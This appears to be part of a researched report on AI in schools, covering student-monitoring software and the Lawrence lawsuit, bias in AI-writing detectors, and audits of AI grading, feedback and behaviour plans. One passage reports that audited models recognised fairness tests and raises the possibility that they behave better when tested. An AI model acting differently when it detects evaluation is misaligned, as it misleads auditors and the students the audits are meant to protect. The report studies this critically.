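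The district's $162,000 contract with Gaggle ended in the summer of 2025. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* quotes the superintendent telling the court that the district "has stopped using Gaggle to monitor students". The district had switched to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote, and it did not mention the change in the court papers it filed that October. The students amended their complaint to cover the new software, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*.

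The students have won the public records part of the case. Student journalists had asked for contracts and internal messages about the switch and waited months for a meaningful response. In June 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith under the Kansas Open Records Act, as the Lawrence Journal-World reported, and later ordered it to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal fees and costs. The ruling did not address whether the monitoring was lawful. As of late September 2026 the main case was continuing, with a jury trial set for January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

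The district has not settled its own rules on AI. In October 2026 the board disbanded its AI committee, which had met only four times and recommended no specific policy, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district’s AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (2026).

### Does monitoring prevent suicide and violence?

Schools can point to individual students whom monitoring helped. A counsellor in Vancouver, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, received three or four alerts a month and said families often had not known about the problem. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking typed messages for Gaggle to pick up, knowing that a staff member would read them. At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Lightspeed's software caught two students typing something threatening about a teacher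 and then deleting it. A student there said staff took the two away about five minutes later.

Vendors make much larger claims. GoGuardian says Beacon has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The school district in Neosho, Missouri, averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, and the company credits Beacon with reducing that to zero. But numbers this small can fall to zero for a while by chance. The 20,000 figure is even harder to assess, because nobody can observe what those students would have done without an alert.

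The main statistical evidence for a benefit is a preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares youth suicide rates from 2018 to 2022 in 65 counties with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 control counties. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that tests whether the gap between two groups changed after an event, assuming the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

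A fall of that size would be remarkable, and there are reasons to doubt that Beacon caused all of it. Districts chose to buy the software, and those that kept using it may also have had more money or more counsellors. The pandemic affected counties differently, which weakens the assumption that their suicide rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. Beacon covers only students in the districts that use it, whereas a county's youth suicide rate can include young people outside them. The preprint says its causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian (2025) repeats the caution in a blog post, but a footnote begins "We analyzed", which suggests the company took part in the research. In The Pitch, the finding had become a company claim that counties using the software have 26% lower youth suicide rates.

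In 2023, researchers at RAND, an independent research institute, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks from monitoring software, and said that no research had comprehensively examined how these programs affect youth suicide prevention. O'Daffer and colleagues reached a similar view of the research two years later. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that monitoring fails, but it does mean that a school board buying the software is relying mostly on anecdotes and the vendor's own figures.

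Vancouver's latest contract costs $328,036 for three years, which the reporters compare to the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, argues that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors to respond. But one counsellor cannot read 22,000 students' messages overnight, and RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) notes that staff shortages are one reason schools turned to the software. The software may also become less effective as students learn to avoid it. The anonymous Vancouver counsellor said that students find a workaround once they know it is flagging them.

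### LGBTQ students and students with disabilities

Depression and suicidal thoughts are more common among LGBTQ students than among their classmates, and many of these students look for help online. They are therefore more likely to write things the software flags, and an alert can reveal their sexuality or gender identity as well as the danger. In the Vancouver screenshots, at least six students had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Even if that alert was right about the self-harm, it may have left the student less safe at home.

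Monitoring does not necessarily protect these students from bullying either, because schools may not act on the warnings they receive. Schools in Owasso, Oklahoma, received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in 2023–24, including 168 for harassment. In 2024 Nex Benedict, a nonbinary student at Owasso High School, died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal civil rights investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, mainly homophobic bullying.

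There is much less evidence about students with disabilities. O'Daffer and colleagues list excessive discipline of these students among the possible harms of automated monitoring, along with higher false positive rates for Black students, but their study did not measure either. The concern is reasonable because a student with a long-term mental health condition may write about it often, and one whose disability affects how they express anger may sound more threatening than they are. Without error rates broken down by group, nobody can say how often either leads to a wrong alert.

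Family income also affects how closely students are watched. Education Week (2021) described how a student whose only computer comes from the school has all their private searches monitored, while a classmate with a personal laptop can use that instead. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland's father asked if she could bring her own laptop, and the district refused. She told the reporters that she had stopped looking up anything personal on her school Chromebook, even questions about her period.

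### What teachers think

Most teachers seem to support the aim of monitoring, and nine in ten secondary teachers in one survey said their schools did it. GoGuardian cites a 2022 Morning Consult poll in which nearly 90% of parents, teachers and administrators supported technology that could help detect signs that students might harm themselves or others. That much support is unsurprising because the wording included a benefit and no drawback. The poll is therefore weak evidence of whether teachers would accept two false alarms for every real concern.

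The evidence from Durham is better because staff there had tried the software. The district piloted Gaggle in 2021, and surveys showed that most staff found it helpful. But after one teacher promised a student that their answer to a mental health assignment would stay confidential, Gaggle alerted school officials to it. Glenn Thompson, a student at the school, told the board that nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known about the pilot. In 2023 the board voted to stop using Gaggle, deciding that it was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

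Both accounts of Durham can be true, because staff who receive alerts see the students the software helps, while classroom teachers are more likely to see students who stop confiding. Ray and Boitey (2026), in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, report that students say surveillance makes them less likely to trust adults at school or to open up about their mental health. The article is mostly about cameras and weapon detection, so it is only indirect evidence about software that reads essays. But the Lawrence figures suggest that ordinary schoolwork regularly triggers alerts, so a teacher who sets a personal essay under such a system cannot honestly promise that nobody else will read it.

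In Lawrence, the dispute also involved Abbi Epperson-Ladd, the teacher who advises the student newspaper, The Budget. The plaintiffs allege that after they sued, a school official named Rials told her that the paper could not cover the lawsuit, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. Rials later told the court that student journalists were free to report on any topic. The students asked for a restraining order that would also have barred the district from punishing Epperson-Ladd. Judge Vratil denied it in August 2025, noting that the district had lifted the publication ban and that Kansas law already protects advisers who refuse to censor student journalists. The Budget had held its story on the lawsuit until it had some assurance that Epperson-Ladd would not face repercussions.

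## AI-writing detectors and students wrongly accused

Districts buy monitoring software, but a teacher can start using an AI-writing detector without the district, by pasting an essay into a website. The detector returns a label or a score, usually with no reasons. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector has nothing comparable to the copied page that plagiarism software can show, so nobody can check the result against evidence. A wrongly accused student has to find some other way to prove they wrote the essay. A widely reported 2023 study suggested that this would happen far more often to people writing in a second language.

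### How a detector scores an essay

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model works through the essay and calculates, for each word, how likely that word was given the words before it. After "she poured herself a cup of", "tea" is very likely and "gravel" is not. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

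Here N is the number of words and P is the probability of each word given the earlier ones. If every word had a one-in-four chance, the perplexity would be 4. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, which the detector treats as a sign of machine writing.

People with a small vocabulary also tend to choose predictable words. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who co-wrote the 2023 study, told Education Week (2023) that English learners may rely on common words while they build their vocabulary, which makes a false flag more likely. Misspelt words are hard to predict, so mistakes make a false flag less likely. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found that in Czech, where word endings change a great deal, essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than those by native speakers. Among English learners,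 those who use simple words correctly are therefore probably most at risk from this kind of detector.

Other detectors are classifiers. Like monitoring software, they learn from labelled examples, in this case essays by people and essays by AI. Some use features chosen by their developers, such as perplexity or style, while others learn directly from the raw text. Hao (2026) explains in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that classifiers trained on raw text are slightly more accurate on essays like their training examples, but their decisions are hard to explain and their accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar kinds of writing.

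Researchers disagree about whether trained detectors avoid the vocabulary problem. Al Ali and colleagues found only a weak link between a text's predictability and its scores from the newer detectors they tested. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concludes that trained detectors still respond largely to how typical the wording is.

With either method, a higher cut-off score means that fewer honest students are wrongly flagged but more AI writing is missed, the same trade-off as in monitoring software.

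### The 2023 study

In March 2023, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89.

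The researchers then had ChatGPT simplify the eighth-graders' wording, as if a non-native speaker had written it. The average false positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. This result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had altered the text, but the simplified essays were also measurably more predictable. Al Ali and colleagues later measured the original essays with a newer language model. Their averages correspond to a perplexity of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

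The study was small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also had different writing tasks as well as different levels of English, since one was writing for an exam and the other for school. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detectors on Russian text, argues that part of such a gap may come from the conditions in which a group usually writes. Exam essays often follow a rehearsed pattern, which probably makes anyone's writing look more mechanical.

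### How newer detectors perform

The leading commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020. Each detector wrongly flagged 1% or less of the news articles, blogs, novels and résumés. On short product and restaurant reviews, the rate reached about 2.4%. A free detector built on an older model, RoBERTa, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the passages, depending on the type of writing. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these passages, which makes every detector look more accurate. None of the passages was a student essay.

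University applications are closer to schoolwork. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined applications to an American master's programme in public policy, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT could have played much part. In those years, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram flagged at least one from 0.3%. Each applicant submitted about five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. This is good news, though adults competing for a graduate place may not write much like 14-year-olds who are learning English.

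The largest independent test on school essays used weaker detectors. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag English learners, but only four showed an effect that was both statistically significant and more than minor. Among English learners, the detectors flagged non-white students more often than white ones. They tended to flag students from poorer families less often than others. However, six of the 16 detectors, including two of the four with a clear bias, did worse than chance at telling AI essays from human ones. The results are a strong warning against free detectors but provide little evidence about the products schools pay for.

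False positive rates can vary widely between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same documents. The four detectors that used the simplest measures of predictability flagged nearly every manuscript.

Paying for a detector does not guarantee fairness either. Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on Liang's essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The 23% rate is well below the 2023 average of 61%, but the gap between the two groups is still large, and predictability did not explain it. In Czech, Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

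Vendors report almost no bias. GPTZero says that in November 2026 its latest version flagged none of Liang's 91 essays. It says the detector also flagged none of 10,402 American school essays, including 914 by English learners and 1,172 by students with disabilities. The company had not trained the detector on the school essays, but it could have trained it on Liang's, which have been public since 2023. Zero errors in 914 essays is still statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3% for English learners.

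Turnitin, whose detector is built into plagiarism software that many schools already use, has reported false positive rates of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words. It acknowledged a significant gap between the two groups on shorter texts, and much homework is shorter than 300 words.

Hao argues that schools should not overreact to the 2023 findings, because two later studies on a large set of exam essays found that carefully built detectors need not be biased. Hao co-wrote both studies and works for ETS, the company that runs the TOEFL, so the finding is not entirely independent, but it fits the results from university applications. The best commercial detectors probably flag few long essays as AI-written when students wrote them without help, and the rate is probably similar for English learners and other students. For schoolchildren, most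 of the evidence comes from detector companies.

Detectors have more trouble with writing that is partly AI-assisted. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of research papers. Neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI tool lightly edited human-written abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of them and Pangram flagged 64% to 80%. Students who write their own essays and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar face much the same risk of being flagged, and English learners have the most reason to ask for this help.

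Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the school allows, and many schools have not decided. eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, summarising RAND surveys, reports that only 34% of teachers said their school or district had a policy on AI and academic integrity.

### False accusations in 1,000 honest essays

Suppose a school checks 1,000 honest essays, 200 of them by English learners. If teachers accuse every student whose essay the detector flags, the number of false accusations depends on the error rate for each group. The table uses three pairs of rates from the research above.

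| Source of the error rates | English learners accused (of 200) | Other students accused (of 800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, average of seven detectors (61.2% and 5.2%) | 122 | 42 | 164 |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Plagramme (23.1% and 0%) | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Turnitin's own figures (1.4% and 1.3%) | 3 | 10 | 13 |

English learners write a fifth of the essays, but at the 2023 rates they receive three-quarters of the accusations. At Turnitin's rates they receive 3 of the 13 accusations, close to their share of the essays, but 13 students still have to defend honest work.

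The risk also grows with each essay. At an error rate of 1.4%, a student who hands in 20 essays a year has about a one-in-four chance of at least one false flag, if errors occur at random. If errors depend on a student's writing style, fewer students will be falsely accused, but the same ones will be accused repeatedly. This may matter for autistic students. Some anecdotes describe detectors mistaking their writing for AI, but there is much less research on them than on English learners.

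### From a flag to an accusation

Detectors are common in American schools. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, 68% of teachers said they used them in 2023–24 (Youth Today, 2024). In a 2025 survey of public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them (Fortune, 2026). The two surveys probably counted users differently, so use may not have fallen.

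There is much less evidence about how sure teachers are of the detectors' results. In the 2023–24 survey, 64% of respondents knew of students who had faced consequences for using AI on an assignment. Some of those students had used it, but the figure does show that some teachers act on their suspicions. Soumil Goyal, a high school senior in Houston, told Education Week (2024) that he feared meeting a teacher who was "100 percent certain" and wrong. Half of the students in RAND's surveys worried about being falsely accused.

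Michigan Public (2025) reported that a student named Ostovitz in Prince George's County, Maryland, was accused of using AI. According to someone who attended a meeting about the accusation, the teacher no longer believed it afterward. The district declined to make the teacher available for an interview. The dispute ended well because somebody talked to the teacher and the teacher was willing to reconsider. That conversation may be much harder for a student who is still learning English or whose parents are.

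In January 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding that AI had written all of a paper submitted by a student named Newby. The court held that the university had not given Newby a proper chance to appeal and had relied too heavily on a Turnitin result, according to DoNews' *美学生因AI检测误判胜诉，高校反思工具可靠性* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief that is a weak source for the details. Newby had submitted results from several other detectors, all of which put the likelihood of AI writing at 0%. Those results make it hard to treat one detector's score as proof that AI wrote the paper, though they do not prove that Newby did.

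A teacher's own judgement is not a reliable check on the software. Expert annotators in a study by Stowe and colleagues sorted essays into human-written and AI-written with 45% to 53% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The admissions officers in Isley's study did better than chance but far worse than commercial detectors. A teacher who already suspects a student may also treat a high score as confirmation, even if simple prose caused both the suspicion and the score.

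Hao recommends comparing take-home essays with students' in-class writing and checking records of how they wrote an essay, such as keystroke logs or even video. These records could quickly clear a wrongly accused student, but collecting them would mean monitoring students more closely as they write.

### Why teachers use detectors anyway

The Center for Democracy & Technology attributes teachers' overreliance on detectors to schools leaving them to deal with student AI use largely on their own (eSchool News' *Despite guidance, generative AI remains a challenge for educators* (2024)). Survey figures reported by K-12 Dive fit this explanation. In 2023–24, only about a third of teachers had received guidance on what to do if they suspected a student of breaking the rules on AI, and 37% had received training in spotting AI use. A detector is quick and looks objective to a teacher with 120 essays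 to mark and no policy to follow.

A false flag also harms the student most, whereas a teacher who misses AI writing gives an undeserved grade and may feel foolish. Teachers may rarely find out that a flag was false, because an honest student without proof looks much like a dishonest one. Some teachers probably have not heard of the bias, and others may reasonably believe that newer detectors have fixed it.

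Concern about bias does not seem to reduce the use of detectors much. In the 2023–24 survey, special education teachers used them more than teachers in general (76% against 68%), although some of their students may write in ways that a detector could misread. Concern about cheating encourages the use of detectors, since a teacher who distrusts AI has a reason to use software advertised as detecting it. Wariness of AI can therefore increase the use of one kind of AI tool, and a survey limited to whether teachers worry about AI would not show this.

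Privacy concerns do not seem to discourage teachers much from using detectors either. A teacher who pastes a student's essay into a free detector sends student data to a company that the district may never have approved.

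## Grades and behaviour plans that change with a student's background

Bias can also affect tools that mark essays, comment on them or suggest how a school should handle a student, but a single result isn't enough to reveal it. A teacher who sees a mark of 72 can't tell whether the software would have given the same essay 75 under a different student name.

### How an audit works

Researchers use audits to test whether a student's background changes the grades or behaviour plans that software produces. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names and found that white-sounding names got more call-backs than Black-sounding ones, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes. To audit a classroom tool, a researcher makes copies of one essay or case file that differ only in the student's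 name, or in a phrase such as "the student is Hispanic". The software processes each copy many times, because a language model can give the same essay 81 on one run and 84 on the next. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the name or phrase caused the difference, since nothing else changed.

The measured effect of a student's background depends on which detail the researcher changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an analysis of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A test that changes a student's name can therefore get a different result from one that changes the student's stated race or type of school.

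In other studies, a model scores real essays that trained people have already scored, and the researchers check whether its scores differ from the human scores more for some groups than for others. This is closer to ordinary grading, but it treats the human scores as correct, and they may be biased themselves.

### Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, published a risk assessment of four AI teacher assistants: Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated them a moderate risk overall. Its most serious finding concerned behaviour intervention plans, which set out how adults should respond when a student is disruptive or aggressive. It tested only Gemini and MagicSchool on these plans.

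Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test in which researchers requested plans for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names associated with white students and 50 times with names associated with Black students, half of them male and half female. The plans for Black-coded names were more punitive overall, and those for white-coded names more supportive. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression, with reinforcement for good behaviour. Kareem's plan included defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

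These three plans are less alarming than the headline. An immediate response is not necessarily harsh, and the main problem with Kareem's plan is its lack of detail. The finding depends on the pattern across all the plans, and the press accounts omit how large the difference was and how the researchers identified punitive plans.

A teacher could not have spotted the pattern. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025) that the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" one at a time, and that the differences appeared only when he compared the whole sets. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software had a large bias and recommended stern measures in 60% of plans for Black students and 40% of plans for white students. A researcher would need nearly 100 plans for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting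 the bias, and a test with 50 in each group would miss it about half the time. A teacher might request a handful of plans in a year, each for a student with different problems.

Google switched off the Classroom shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies, saying it wanted to do more testing. Teachers could presumably still type the request themselves. Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat they could not replicate the findings. MagicSchool, whose website had promoted its assistant as "an unbiased tool" for decisions about restorative practices, also said it tells users not to enter students' names.

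A failure to replicate may mean that the original pattern was a fluke, that the companies had changed their software, or that the companies ran a different test. Outsiders cannot tell which without the prompts and outputs from both sides. I would treat the Common Sense result as a good reason for further testing, not as a measured rate of bias. The group's advice to schools does not depend on that result. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools to avoid using AI for behaviour plans, progress reports and the legal plans that set out support for students with disabilities, because these require someone to combine information from many sources over a long period.

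### Essays that people had already scored

The most widely reported study of AI grading comes from the testing company ETS. According to The Hechinger Report, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6 using the same scoring guide. Neither the raters nor the model was told the students' race.

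GPT-4o scored every group lower than the raters did, with an overall average of 2.8 against their 3.7. The gap was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 for Asian Americans, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the raters. The ETS researchers did not know why.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o rarely gave top scores. The human raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave that score to three. A scorer that almost never gives top marks will lower scores most for the group that writes the most top essays, which in this collection was Asian Americans. Comparing students with the same human score would show how much of the extra penalty remained. The direction of the error also varies between systems. On the TOEFL, an older ETS program called e-rater tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did.

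A later test found much less bias. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays by middle and high school students. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that usually receive that score. With this prompt, the model's average score for each group of students was close to the human average.

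The researchers measured gaps with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. English learners scored lower than other students by a d of 0.34. The gap was 0.38 for low-income students and 0.08 between boys and girls. Asian students outscored Black students by 0.71, but the human raters' scores showed a gap in the same direction. A gap alone cannot separate unfair scoring from real differences in what schools have taught these students, so Chalkbeat goes too far when it cites a finding of this kind, lower scores for Black than for Asian students, as evidence that AI replicates racial bias in grading.

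GPT-4o's main weakness in this test was that it gave too many 3s and 4s and no 6s, so strong writers scored too low and weak writers too high. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found that agreement was generally moderate to good. Even with this level of average agreement, errors can be larger for one group.

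### The same work with a different label

Melissa Warr and colleagues at two US universities ran some of the earliest experiments that changed only the description of the student, giving ChatGPT identical passages of student writing with different stated races, family incomes and types of school. According to Mishra's (2023) summary in *BAIS*, stating any race raised the scores compared with a neutral prompt, and scores for "Black" and "White" students did not differ significantly. However, low-income or public school students scored lower than affluent students at elite private schools. A review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), adds that the order of the prompts also affected the scores. A teacher who marks a whole class in one chat may therefore give students slightly different marks depending on whose essay came before theirs.

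A follow-up study shows how easily an audit can mislead. In the original study, the team changed one word in a passage so that the student liked either rap or classical music. The scores differed, and the team concluded that the software was racist. Readers objected that the internet is full of claims that classical music makes people cleverer, which could explain the gap without race. Warr, Mishra and Oster (2024), in *Racist or just biased?*, therefore compared rap with country music, and the effect disappeared. Across five models, the largest difference was 1.7 points out of 100, and it favoured the rap fan. The team still believes that generative AI reflects society's racial biases, although this result complicates its case.

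*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a third-grade essay a higher score when the prompt called the student "White" instead of "Black", the opposite of the earlier result on stated race. This was a demonstration on a single essay, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

The most careful test of recent models comes from outside education. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated Black applicants about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which was below the researchers' threshold.

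Current models may simply be fairer, but they may also have recognised that they were being tested. When the researchers later showed the models transparent tests with near-identical files and asked what the requests were for, the models identified them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. Software that responds differently when tested could look fairer in an audit than in a classroom. The researchers therefore also disguised the comparison by mixing in candidates of varying quality, and still found no significant effect. Their ranking test could rule out a penalty of the size earlier work had reported in hiring, but not in lending or medical triage. They also did not ask the models for written advice, which is where the Common Sense pattern appeared.

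Descriptions of a student's family circumstances seem to matter more than names. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 short case descriptions and paired each with 15 labels, from "a student" to "low-income" or "Asian female". Six models, acting as school counsellors, answered three multiple-choice questions about each version of each case, giving 243,000 answers. In about 15% of the combinations of label, situation and level of detail, the answers differed significantly from those for plain "a student".

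Income had the most consistent effect. When a case contained only the label, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points lower than "a student" on a four-point scale for life after graduation, and affluent students 0.39 higher. Vague descriptions produced an average bias of 0.19 in either direction, while concrete facts such as grades and attendance cut this to 0.07. Among the models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest class differences, while GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference for only one of the 14 groups. The label-only case is artificial, since no counsellor should advise a student on the basis of one adjective, but a teacher in a hurry may type something close to it.

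### Comments that change with the label

Written feedback may be more sensitive than scores to a student's background. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (*Marked Pedagogies*, 2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, first without any description of the writer, then with labels such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation". For each label, they identified the 20 words that most distinguished its comments and measured how much of the feedback consisted of those words.

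When an essay was labelled as an English learner's, the model's comments concentrated on spelling and verb forms, with less advice about evidence and argument than the same essay received without a label. The label raised the share of words typical of feedback to English learners from 4.9% to 8.7%. When the student was labelled Black, the share of words typical of feedback to Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, and the comments contained more praise, such as "powerful", and less criticism. In comments to students labelled female, the model wrote that it "loved" their confidence. One comment to a student labelled Hispanic suggested adding "family responsibilities" to the argument.

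The researchers acknowledge that some adjustment is good teaching, since an English learner may want help with verbs. But adding a label displaced advice that the same essay otherwise received. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. The study counted words in the comments and did not test whether the comments made students write better or worse. Sparks (2026) notes in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the study also left out the newest models. The four it tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are commonly used in classroom tools.

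### A two-point gap at the pass mark

Average gaps of a point or two matter at a cut-off. Suppose two groups of 1,000 students write equally well, and each group's fair marks follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark is 60, so 159 students in the first group fail. In the second group, the software takes the same number of points off every mark.

| Points taken off | Average mark | Students below 60 | Students at 90 or above |
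|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 159 | 23 |
| 1 | 69 | 184 | 18 |
| 2 | 68 | 212 | 14 |
| 5 | 65 | 309 | 6 |

A two-point penalty raises the number of failing students by 53, or a third. These additional students had all earned between 60 and 62. The penalty also removes about 40% of the top marks, which matters if a school uses them to choose students for advanced classes. In the ETS test, Asian American students lost an extra quarter-point on a six-point scale. If scores on that scale had a standard deviation of one, the loss would equal about 2.5 points here. Those students were the strongest writers in the collection, so they would have lost mainly top marks.

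None of this would be visible to the teacher, who would see a class average of 68 and a few more borderline fails.

### Teachers are biased too

Software with some bias could still be fairer than the person it replaces. Tan and colleagues review research in which teachers, especially white teachers, overpraise students from minority groups and hold back substantive criticism, partly for fear of appearing racist. The models showed much the same pattern. Research that Adamczyk and colleagues cite found that teachers expect less of poorer students than of equally able better-off students, and recommend them less often for demanding courses.

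In the counselling study, the models rated Black girls higher for college than an unlabelled student, whereas earlier research had found that teachers underestimated them. When a case described a student negatively without any figures, the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than "a student". Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected the models during training. Students who benefit may not complain, but their higher ratings are still not based on their work.

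None of the studies above gave teachers and models the same essays with the same swapped labels, which would be the fairest comparison. They therefore cannot show whether replacing a teacher's mark with a model's would make grading more or less fair. A biased teacher affects one set of classes, and the student will have another teacher next year, whereas a biased model can affect every school that uses it, for years. But a district can check a model for bias by running it on the same essay 1,000 times, which it could not ask a teacher to do.

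### Would hiding names work?

Removing names takes almost no effort, protects privacy, and should help with any bias that a name triggers. But the explicit labels had larger effects in Tan and colleagues' study, and a teacher may add those on purpose to get better feedback. Software connected to a school's student records can also use them without the teacher typing anything.

Specific information about a student can improve the result, as the counselling study found. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she leaves out personal context and gives the tool her rubric and a goal. For example, she might say that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. This tells the software what to work on without giving it a category that it could stereotype.

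Removing a student's name from an essay does not remove clues to their background from the writing. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess from essays alone whether the writer was a native English speaker. It was right about 82% of the time, but about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always guessing "native" would have been more accurate. When GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly, its scores for non-native writers were less accurate than those for native writers by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, but this difference almost vanished when it guessed wrongly. This may mean that the model marks people differently once their writing reveals a second language, though the essays it recognised may also have been harder to score. Gender made little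 difference.

Language models can lower a student's grade for writing style even when told to ignore it. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then made versions with grammar mistakes, slang or non-native phrasing. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded them out of 10 with instructions to ignore grammar and informal language. In essays, slang still lowered the grade by 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.9, and grammar mistakes by 0.6 and 0.3. In mathematics and programming, almost none of the differences were significant.

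The study used only 20 essay questions, and some of the lost marks may have been fair, because rewriting an argument in slang may weaken it. Even so, software told to ignore grammar may not do so.

### Human review and routine tests

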